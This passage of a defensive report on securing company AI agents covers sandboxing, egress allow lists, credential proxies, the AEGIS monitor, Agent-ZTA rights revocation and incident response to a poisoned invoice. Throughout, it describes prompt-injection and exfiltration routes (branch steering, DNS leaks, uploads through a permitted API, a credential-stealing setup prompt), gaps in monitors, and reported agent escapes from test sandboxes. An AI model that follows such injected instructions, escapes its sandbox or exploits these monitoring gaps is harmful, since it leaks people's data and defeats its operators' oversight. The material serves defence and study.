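This problem is especially severe for agents that operate a screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write branches for everything it might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie banner. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

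An attacker can also choose which of the program's branches runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program had a branch for closing such banners, so when the quarantined model reported the fake one, the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Labels offer little help because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could test. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or checking with a second model, catches some of these attacks but gives no guarantee.

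Hidden text can still make the agent give the clerk a false answer, because the clerk is allowed to read it and Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential. They say a company can apply the checks to answers too. A less restrictive option would be to tell the clerk that the answer is based on the supplier's text, much as Microsoft suggests displaying the origin of untrusted data in approval prompts.

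Labels also tend to spread as an agent reads more data. After a long session, everything the agent writes may count as untrusted, and nobody may be allowed to see it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Microsoft acknowledges the problem in its product, where one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context.

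Variables are the main remedy in both CaMeL and FIDES, and they keep the guarantee. Other proposals give up some certainty in return for more freedom:

- Graded labels would estimate how much an output owes to each source, instead of treating every source as fully present.
- Signed provenance would let an agent follow documentation or accept code changes from a maintainer whose identity it can verify.
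- *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) records every private record the agent has read and gives the full list to a checker, which looks for paraphrases and coded references in the outgoing text.

All of these except the signature depend on a judgment that an attacker can try to influence. A signature proves who sent the text but not that the text is safe, and the poisoned invoice came from the supplier's real account. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company might upgrade a document to "trusted" after a classifier has cleared it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

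Finally, someone has to write the labels and policies. For each tool on a new MCP server, Microsoft's labeling gateway needs a description of the output's structure, a function that carries labels from the arguments to the result, and a policy. Microsoft suggests reducing this work by using the descriptions that come with some tools. A tool that only reads from a closed system could run freely, one that reads from the open web could accept only public arguments, and one that can destroy data could always require review.

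Labeling the accounts payable agent's four tools is manageable, but adding a tool later without labeling it creates a risk. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, and the company has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. If the department adds a fifth tool to download invoices from suppliers' websites and forgets to label it, the next poisoned invoice it downloads will enter the context window as trusted text.

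## Isolating agents and controlling what leaves

Labels and gateway rules work only on tool calls that pass through the software enforcing them. That is enough while the accounts payable agent has a few fixed tools. But suppose the department adds a tool that runs short Python scripts so the agent can compare suppliers' spreadsheets with the company's orders. The gateway can detect a request to run a script, but it can't reliably predict what the script will do. The script can read any file and contact any server its process has access to, and it may bypass the gateway.

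The company therefore has to restrict the environment in which the script runs. Network engineers call this segmentation. They divide a system into zones so that someone who takes over one zone doesn't automatically get into the next. This is another way to shrink the implicit trust zone, this time around the company's own software.

### What a sandbox separates

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the program shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and hardware. Anthropic describes four kinds in its advice on deploying agents.

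| Sandbox | What it separates | What the program still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The files a process may use and the servers it may contact | The kernel |
| Container | Its own view of files, running processes and the network | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus a substitute kernel that handles most of the program's requests | Limited access to the real kernel |
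| Virtual machine | A complete system with its own kernel | The hardware, and the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines |

A program in an ordinary container sends its requests directly to the shared kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape. With gVisor, malicious code would have to get past gVisor before it could reach the shared kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a flaw in it does not directly expose the host computer. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because hypervisors can have flaws too.

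Firecracker, a minimal system for running virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. This overhead is low enough for a company to give every task a new virtual machine and delete it afterwards, along with anything an attacker left on it.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

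An agent in any of these sandboxes can still use whatever the company has given it access to, including the spreadsheets, tools and permitted servers. The poisoned invoice and EchoLeak would both work inside the strongest virtual machine, because neither attack needs to escape it.

Some agents break out of their isolation. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites escapes from both containers and virtual machines. Its design puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks the agent's file and network requests in another. Special hardware protects the two from each other and from the host computer. The checks should keep working even if the agent takes over its entire virtual machine, but the design does not cover misuse of a remote service that the policy allows the agent to use.

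### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent cannot leak a credential it never had, so a proxy outside the sandbox usually handles credentials. The agent sends the proxy a request without one. The proxy checks the destination, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the response.

Some programs won't start without a key, so *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the agent a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key in one specific field, and only in requests to the services the key belongs to. If the placeholder or the key appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it. The proxy also removes the key from responses, in case a service repeats it.

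A proxy can check the action as well as the destination. When Claude Code on the web sends code to GitHub, Anthropic's proxy attaches the login only after verifying that the code is going to the agreed branch.

*Agyn* puts credentials in separate containers instead. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform for running many agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across machines. If the accounts payable agent ran on it, a task would go like this:

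1. A clerk sends the agent a message. The platform obtains a new X.509 certificate for this one instance of the agent and starts a group of containers.
2. The agent runs in the main container. The MCP servers for the mailbox and the ledger run in containers of their own, with separate files and processes. The containers share only a local network connection.
3. The platform puts the ledger password into the ledger server's container and the mail password into the mail server's. The agent's container gets neither.
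4. The agent uses its certificate to connect to the company's other services, and the network refuses any connection that no policy permits.
5. After five idle minutes, the platform stops the containers and deletes the agent's network identity. It keeps the conversation and the agent's disk for the next message.

An attacker who takes over the mail server's container won't find the ledger password there. But a hijacked agent can still read the ledger through the ledger server, which uses the password on the agent's behalf, so the company also needs rules for each call. The saved disk is another weak point, because if an attacker gets the agent to write a false note, the note will be there when the agent restarts.

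Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes *Agyn*. Their evaluation is a table of seven features in which only *Agyn* has all seven, and they report no attack tests or performance measurements. The operator chooses how strongly to isolate the containers, so a buyer who knows only that an agent runs on *Agyn* cannot tell whether it shares a kernel with other software.

### What an allow list lets through

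Egress is data leaving a controlled environment. An egress allow list names the destinations an agent may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks all others. This stops the simplest theft, in which the agent sends files straight to the attacker's server.

Isolation also works when the model has no sign of an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defenses rely on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials file out of the sandbox would still have prevented the credentials from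 leaking.

An allow list has to cover name lookups too. To find a server, a program looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), and the query can reach a name server that the domain's owner runs. A script can therefore leak stolen text by putting it into a name under the attacker's domain and looking that name up, without connecting to the attacker's site. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that a research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. *Tracekit Box* closes this route by giving the virtual machine no network card. A proxy on the host looks up names and blocks internal addresses, even if a permitted name leads to one.

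Theft through permitted destinations is harder to prevent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in a virtual machine and by default could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own interface, which it needs to reach the model. In January 2026, PromptArmor found a way to steal files through that interface, as Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Hidden instructions in a file told the agent to upload the user's other files to Anthropic's file storage with a key that the attacker had supplied. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

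Anthropic now treats each entry on an allow list as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function that the domain offers. Anthropic also added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. A proxy that Anthropic wrote itself had failed, while the widely used isolation software had not. A company that builds its own proxy should probably test it more thoroughly than anything else in the sandbox.

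*Sandlock* (2026) argues for finer rules that filter by HTTP method and path, meaning the type of request and the part of the service it addresses. The company could then allow requests to the model but block file uploads to the same domain. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents that use a browser. Any click that changes something on a website eventually sends a request to the site's server, and a filter can check that request.

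Such filters have to read encrypted traffic, so the company must install a proxy that decrypts it and make the agent's software trust the proxy's certificate. Without decryption, a filter can read little more than the server name the program gives, and Anthropic warns that a program can sometimes give a permitted name but reach a different site.

Even a precise filter can't help much if the agent's job is to publish text. An agent that works on GitHub can hide stolen data in a bug report, a comment or a proposed code change. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes automated agents that can only queue such posts. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the task allows that kind of post, limits the number (to three code proposals, for instance) and removes secrets and unwanted links. A filter can find passwords by their format, but it can't find payment history in a polite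 email that way.

### Routes left to the accounts payable agent

A sensible allow list for the accounts payable agent has four entries: the mail server, the ledger, the model provider and a document service where large suppliers upload their invoices. The table is based on the worst case, in which the attacker's text can make the agent run any script.

| Destination | How data could get out | Narrower rule | What remains possible |
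|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | The agent emails records to anyone | Only the supplier's address on file | The agent sends records to a supplier's mailbox that the attacker controls |
| Document service | A script uploads records to the attacker's account | Only downloads, using the department's login | Very little, if the agent can choose only from a list of existing files |
| Model provider | A script uploads records with the attacker's key | Only requests to the model, using the company's key | The provider still receives everything the model reads |
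| Ledger | The agent writes records into a field that a supplier will see, such as a payment reference | Software fills in the reference from the order number | Very little |

The narrower rules close most of these routes while still letting the agent do most of its work. The route to the model provider has to stay open because the provider needs the text to run the model. The company can limit what it exposes there through contracts and by putting less text into the context window. This route does not give the attacker a copy as long as the company's own key is the only one that works.

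Email stays open because the useful reply and the stolen data go to the same server and the same address, so no network rule can block one without blocking the other. The company can use confidentiality labels, have a clerk read the reply, or go back to the fixed template. It can also watch for misuse of permitted routes, though the message may have gone before anyone notices.

If the department later adds the tool that downloads invoices from suppliers' websites, a hijacked agent would have another way to send data out. It could request a page whose address includes the payment history, and whoever runs the website could read that history in the server's log. The tool should therefore accept only addresses that the agent did not write.

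### A healthcare deployment

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes one of the few real deployments to combine these controls, nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents used the OpenClaw framework with Claude models, and each had its own virtual machine. The design has four layers:

- **Isolation:** each agent runs in a gVisor container, so a malicious command affects only that container.
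- **Credential proxy:** a neighboring container holds the keys and adds them to requests. It also limits their destination, size and frequency.
- **Egress policy:** each type of agent has its own allow list. The development agents, for example, can reach Anthropic, GitHub and a project management service.
- **Prompt integrity:** the software attaches verified details about the sender to each message and marks outside text as untrusted. Five written rules tell the model how to treat that text.

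Maiti considers prompt integrity the most brittle of the four layers because it depends on the model following instructions. Maiti therefore relies on the other three to limit the damage when it fails.

An auditing agent called Tony scanned the machines on March 11, 2026, and found four serious problems. One machine had 12 keys in a startup file, and another had an Amazon cloud key in a startup file. On two machines, any user could read the settings file that held the agent's credentials. Tony fixed all four problems the same day. Four medium-severity findings, which involved more files with credentials, remained open. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity.

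These results provide little evidence about the four layers. Maiti reports 90 days of operation, but the dated steps run only from February 3 to March 11, about five weeks. During that time the company added firewalls, tightened file permissions, logged outgoing connections and gave the agents the written rules. Maiti calls the full design the "current migration target", and the comparison of successive versions lists gVisor, the credential proxy and the allow lists only under that target. The audit shows that agents' machines accumulate exposed keys, which is a good reason to use a credential proxy, but it did not test one.

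Maiti also reports no attack tests with success rates. The paper matches the layers to 11 case studies from earlier research on OpenClaw agents and counts nine as directly mitigated. One of the nine is a case of helpful behavior that needed no defense, so eight would be a fairer count. Some of the matches would also benefit from testing. For instance, the operations agents are allowed to contact Slack and Telegram, where an attacker could also have an account. Maiti acknowledges that Tony is the most valuable agent to hijack because it can log in to all nine machines.

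### Government guidance on test sandboxes

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites. NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The document uses "SI", short for super intelligence, which is the government's current term for advanced AI.

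The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents", without sorting them by audience. Most of the technical controls make sense for an ordinary company too:

- Give the agent only the access its task needs.
- Use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible.
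- Limit communication between agents to the intended channels.
- Restrict network access to a strict allow list, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Build a way to stop the agent quickly.
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and flaws.
- Test the controls before relying on them.

Other parts fit a frontier laboratory better. The agencies want developers to block channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that rents access to a model doesn't have its weights. Johnson also reports recommendations to bring in outside auditors and involve top executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, which would be excessive for a mailbox agent.

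The guidance also doesn't set out a plan for prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. They count an action that follows an injected prompt as instructed, even though an attacker wrote the instruction. The poisoned invoice would fall outside this definition, though the same allow list would limit the damage. Anthropic had asked NIST in March for a term for agents that cause harm without an attacker, and the definition provides one.

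Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials and tested shutdown procedures for tests of agents' cyber capabilities. It explicitly excludes production environments, and for the wider risks it refers readers to the joint guidance on adopting agents.

### What isolation costs

The cost in speed is usually modest, at least for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model.

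| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| gVisor, in the healthcare deployment | 2 to 5 milliseconds more per new connection, and file reads 20 to 40 percent slower |
| IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party components | Under 30 percent overhead on most test queries |
| *Airlock* | Under 15 percent on file operations and short network messages, but half or more of the network bandwidth |

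Maiti puts a single model response at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a few extra milliseconds per connection hardly matter. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise expect the lost bandwidth to have little effect on typical agent tasks, though they measured it on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. Overhead matters more for very short jobs, and *Sandlock* points out that setting up a container can be disproportionate for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

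Isolation can also save work. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent because the agent no longer had to ask before acting within the sandbox. Since people approve most prompts without much thought, replacing some of them with a fixed boundary may improve both security and speed.

Isolation also has less visible drawbacks for reliability and oversight. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside its virtual machine, which made the product unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams then found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

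A tight sandbox also prevents some useful work. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other people's software packages. GitHub found that installing these inside the agent's container would have required more openings in the firewall, so it instead lets the agent read most of the host machine's files and hides selected folders. *Tracekit Box* holds a connection to an unlisted site for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it, which lets some legitimate tasks continue but brings back the approval prompts.

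None of these measurements includes the tasks that an allow list prevents. The accounts payable department could count them by running the agent on old invoices and recording which blocked connections it needed. It would probably find few, because the agent uses the same services every day. Restricting email would be a bigger burden, because if a clerk has to check every reply that contains ledger data, the department keeps much of the work it wanted the agent to do.

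## Monitoring agents and responding to a hijack

Some routes out of the company have to stay open for the accounts payable agent to do its job, so the company has to notice quickly when an attacker uses one and limit the damage. Zero trust includes continuous verification, but for an employee this mostly means rechecking the person and the laptop during a session. An agent that has read the poisoned invoice still passes all these checks because its certificate, token and software haven't changed. A monitor therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the task the clerk gave it.

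The gateway checks tool calls one at a time, before they run. A monitor can examine many calls together, compare several agents, and record what a script does inside the sandbox. It often raises an alert only after an action has started, so it does not replace the gateway.

### Limits, baselines and reviewing models

The simplest monitor compares the agent's behavior with fixed limits. For a question about one bill, the agent might be allowed to read one supplier's records, send one email and make no payments. Ordinary code can detect a breach of these limits unambiguously. But limits cover only what their author thought of, and the reply to the paper supplier would stay within all three.

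A learned baseline needs no such list. Software records the agent's normal behavior for a few weeks and then raises an alert when something unusual happens, as when the personnel officer suddenly opens 100 records. This can catch misuse that nobody anticipated, but unusual work, such as a rush of invoices at the end of the year, is often harmless. A new model can also make the baseline obsolete immediately. The baseline would miss the poisoned reply, which looks like routine work.

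The company can also have a second model review the agent's work. Given the clerk's request and the outgoing email, it might flag that the clerk asked about one bill but the email lists a year's payments. Limits and baselines don't assess meaning in this way. However, reviewing models make mistakes, including the one in Claude Code's auto mode. A reviewer that is given the invoice is also given the attacker's text, which could manipulate it too. Showing it only the request and the tool calls reduces that risk but gives it less evidence.

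Johnson reported that US agencies warned in October 2026 against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI systems. That month, Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for researchers to read. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favored a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI. An accounts payable department has far less to read, so it could put fixed limits on everything, have a model review outgoing mail and send the alerts to a clerk.

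*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

### AEGIS on shared scientific computers

AEGIS, the monitoring system for shared supercomputers that Li and colleagues presented in November 2026, mainly uses fixed limits. A scheduler called Slurm runs each agent on these machines as a job. AEGIS monitors a job in five steps:

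1. Before the job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of permitted behavior. It covers files, network destinations, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. The user can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number so that nobody can substitute a looser one.
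2. A probe in the operating system's kernel records system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, connect to a server or start another program. This record does not depend on the model's account of what it is doing.
3. Every second, software on the same machine signs the evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, and raises an alert if one writes to a file location and another soon reads from it in a way that suggests a hidden channel.
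5. AEGIS responds according to the severity of the violation. It slows the job down for a minor one, cuts off shared files for a moderate one and suspends the job for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the credentials.

Slowing an agent down makes sense when the damage grows with the amount of data it moves. Slowing would do little to stop a single harmful email, so a company with an email agent should probably suspend the agent immediately.

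Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, three times each, on a real machine. AEGIS detected all of them.

| Attack | How it works | What AEGIS detected | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | A project's data files contain instructions | Forbidden file and unapproved server | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | A temporary folder that several users' jobs can read contains instructions | Breach of the network rules | 50 bytes |
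| Compromised tool | A tool returns instructions with its results | Access to a sensitive file and data leaving | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One hijacked agent leaves data where another collects it and sends it out | Forbidden file and a link between the agents | 503 bytes |

The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the researchers started each attack halfway through the one-second reporting interval. The delay fell to 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond interval and rose to 5 seconds with a 10-second interval. These figures cover only the time to detection, and stopping the job takes additional time. Even 500 bytes of data would hold the dates and amounts of about 25 payments, at 20 characters per payment.

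The verifier used less than 0.055 percent of the processor's capacity at the one-second interval. The probe added more overhead in a deliberately demanding test, where opening files took 24 percent longer and reading them took 28 percent longer.

Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a simulation to compare AEGIS with other defenses. Network data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two of the four attacks. Analyzing each agent's behavior in isolation detected none. The researchers set up these alternatives themselves, and a specialist might have configured them better.

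AEGIS has an optional list of text patterns from known injections, called signatures. Without the list, AEGIS caught three of the four simulated attacks, or 75 percent. The signatures caught the fourth, which came through a compromised tool. Li and colleagues credit the 75 percent to "the constraint layer alone", but that layer included caps on data volume, detection of sensitive files and the comparison between agents. A list of permitted and forbidden file locations by itself caught none of the attacks.

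In the same simulation, removing any one of four components made AEGIS miss exactly one attack, the one that component was there to catch. This is good evidence that each part works as intended and that the parts do different jobs. Because the tests match the system so closely, they provide little evidence about attacks the researchers did not have in mind. Even if the four attacks were a random sample, catching all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 47 percent.

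The false alarm test was also small. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 normal actions in six workflows, some of them close to the permitted limits. If those actions were typical, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would trigger about 35 false alarms. Li and colleagues say only that they observed no false alarms, not that none can occur.

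AEGIS also depends on a sound kernel, scheduler and verifier, and on a complete profile. At the accounts payable department, it could catch a script that opened another supplier's spreadsheet or contacted a server outside its profile. The poisoned reply would look normal at this level, because the agent connects to the usual mail server and sends a few hundred words. To catch it, the monitor would also need the labels showing whose data the reply contains.

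### How a hijack spreads between agents

The law firm Reed Smith points out that the joint guidance on adopting agents focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own inputs, tools, permissions and memory. An attacker's text can move between such agents by three routes.

Messages are the most direct route. If the sub-agent reads the poisoned invoice and returns a summary that repeats the hidden instruction, the accounts payable agent correctly verifies that the message came from its own sub-agent and may then follow the instruction. The boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found works this way.

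Shared files can delay a hijack. One agent might copy a malicious passage from a supplier's invoice into the department's spreadsheet, and another might open the spreadsheet a week later and treat the passage as company data. The second agent never received anything from the supplier, so its mail log would not explain its behavior. On a supercomputer, the shared file may belong to another user.

Stored memory can bring the text back to the same agent. Suppose the agent saves a note on Monday that the paper supplier has changed banks and that a clerk has confirmed the new account. On Thursday, a different clerk asks how to pay this supplier. The software adds the note to the context window, and the agent repeats the false statement. Deleting the invoice on Tuesday would not have removed the note. None of the four attacks in the AEGIS tests used saved notes.

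All three routes make a stranger's words look like the company's own. The company can counter this by keeping the provenance label on text when an agent passes it on or saves it. For example, a note that an agent writes after reading an invoice should be labeled untrusted and include a reference to that invoice. The company can also keep each supplier's notes separate and delete them after a set time, although the agent will then lose some useful information.

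### Agent-ZTA: one agent's condition, another's rights

When a monitor raises an alert about one agent, the company has to decide what the agents connected to it may still do. Those agents' tokens may be valid for several more minutes. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes rules for this decision.

They distinguish the rights an agent received through a chain of delegation from the rights it can use now. Let D be the rights it received, C(t) what the current containment mode allows at time t, and K(t) what the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and those above it. The agent's usable rights are

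E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

A security report can therefore remove rights or restore them, but it can never give an agent more than D.

The policy decision point records each agent as normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. If the accounts payable agent becomes degraded, its sub-agent can lose rights at its next request, even though the sub-agent's own token has not changed. Reports also affect agents higher up, so if the sub-agent has read a malicious invoice, the system reconsiders what the accounts payable agent may do with the results. This review covers only work that depends on the invoice, so the agent can continue with other suppliers' bills.

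An affected branch can enter a restricted mode or a stricter "jail" mode, in which the agent might be able to read diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate. Khan and Syed point out that jail mode only limits what the policy decision point allows. Isolating the running program still requires a sandbox.

Several cases involve a user and three agents, in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. C has the right to read and write, and A's condition matters only for writing.

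| Situation | Decision about C's requests |
|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | C may read and write |
| A is degraded | C may read but not write |
| A's record is missing or too old | C may not write |
| C has read untrusted text, and its branch is in jail mode | C may not write in this branch; other branches are unaffected |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | Nothing changes |

These outcomes follow from the rules and were not measured. Khan and Syed also derive five properties, including that rights never exceed the original delegation and that restricting one branch does not affect unrelated branches. They ran no attacks and measured no delays, and they acknowledge that a direct test would be needed to show whether the design beats other well-configured systems that take the chain into account.

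Agent-ZTA relies on something like AEGIS to detect hijacks, so a missed attack leaves every right in place. Refusing a request when a record is missing is the safe choice, but it means a broken monitor can stop the payments. The company also has to decide which agents' problems matter for which actions. If it connects them too broadly, one bad invoice can halt the department.

### What the logs need to contain

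The gateway's log of the poisoned reply includes the agent, the clerk, the recipient and the rule that allowed the email, but not the invoice. To trace the email back to its cause, the company also has to record which documents, messages and saved notes were in the context window before each call. It can store each text once and refer to it by a hash. It should also record the versions of the model, the standing instructions and the policy.

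A log of what an agent read and did can show that it sent an email after reading an invoice. This doesn't prove that the invoice caused the email, because the model had read other texts too. Investigators can test whether it did by running the same task with and without the invoice on a copy of the system.

The agent should not be able to change its own log. The joint guidance recommends keeping agents in enclaves without write access to logs, so the gateway and the surrounding software have to do the recording. AEGIS also uses a hash chain to reveal tampering. If eₙ is the newest entry and H is the hash function, the software computes

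hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where ‖ means that it joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

Deleting a disposable sandbox after every task also deletes evidence, so the software has to send the logs elsewhere while the agent is working. In August 2026, CISA told federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). For agents, this means that someone investigating a suspicious email should be able to find the texts that led to it within minutes.

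### Responding to the poisoned invoice

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 offer an outline for responding to a hijack, but only by analogy, because their definition of a control incident excludes hijacks. A hijack is closer to an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has older guidance. But Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, argued in a talk abstract on NIST's website (2026) that every phase of the standard response needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent.

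The agencies recommend preparing for incidents with drills, clear criteria for severity and a written policy for defined scenarios. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident. The accounts payable department could treat blocked attacks as near-misses and investigate whenever the gateway refuses a payment to an unknown account.

Suppose the agent sends its reply to the paper supplier, a reviewing model flags the reply two minutes later, and a clerk confirms that it contains the payment history.

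**Stopping the agent.** The quickest way to stop the agent is to have the policy decision point deny all its calls. The company then pauses the agent's virtual machine without deleting it. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarizes the agencies' response stage as collecting evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. Pausing the machine stops the agent and preserves the contents of its memory, so the company doesn't have to choose between the two. The department should also pause any agent that has received the invoice or a summary of it. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organization that cannot establish the extent of an AI incident may suspend far more than it needs to.

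**The authorization server has to find and revoke the agent's tokens and every token issued from them.** It also has to stop issuing new ones and block the agent's registration and certificate, since the agent's software could otherwise use the clerk's token to request a replacement. The ledger checks a token's signature and expiry itself, so unless it also checks with the authorization server, it may accept a revoked token until the token expires. With the lifetimes in the earlier example, that could be 15 minutes for the agent's token and 5 for the sub-agent's.

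To preserve the evidence, the company suspends automatic deletion and copies the invoice, the agent's context window, its saved notes and the logs from the gateway, ledger and mail server. Staff should be careful about giving this material to another agent for analysis, because it still contains the hidden instructions. Any agent that helps investigate should have no tools that can change or send anything.

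**Clear the poisoned memory.** Staff start with a set S₀ that contains only the invoice. They then add everything that agents wrote after reading something in the set:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {items written after reading any item in Sₙ}

They repeat this until the set stops growing. It may include saved notes, summaries of long conversations, spreadsheets and messages to other agents. Many of these items will be harmless, for the same reason that labels tend to spread too far, so staff can review the important ones and delete the rest. If there is a clean copy of the agent's memory from before the invoice arrived, restoring it may be faster.

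**The department reverses what the agent did.** The finance manager rejects any payments the agent proposed, and a clerk corrects any changes others made on its advice. The email can't be recalled, and the attacker may use the payment history to pose as the supplier, so the department should refuse changes to that supplier's bank details until someone has confirmed them by phone. Reversing actions is much easier if the designers followed the joint guidance and made them reversible from the start.

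**Notifying the people affected.** The agencies list affected parties first, then government, then the public. The paper supplier needs to know that its payment history has leaked and that someone controls its mailbox. A clerk has to phone, because the attacker would read an email. The clerk should call as soon as they have confirmed the leak, while colleagues continue with the other steps. Clerks who used the agent's answers that day need a warning too.

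The agencies want the organization to verify and strengthen its containment before restarting the agent. The department could remove the invoice from the mailbox, restore the fixed email template and test the agent on a copy of the invoice with made-up records. It would restart the agent only if none of those records leaked.

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticizes the October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do ask organizations to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But they wrote the practices mainly for the organization that runs the agent, and its cooperation is voluntary. The paper supplier runs no agent and has no access to the logs. Unless the accounts payable department phones, the supplier may not learn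 that anyone has broken into its mailbox.
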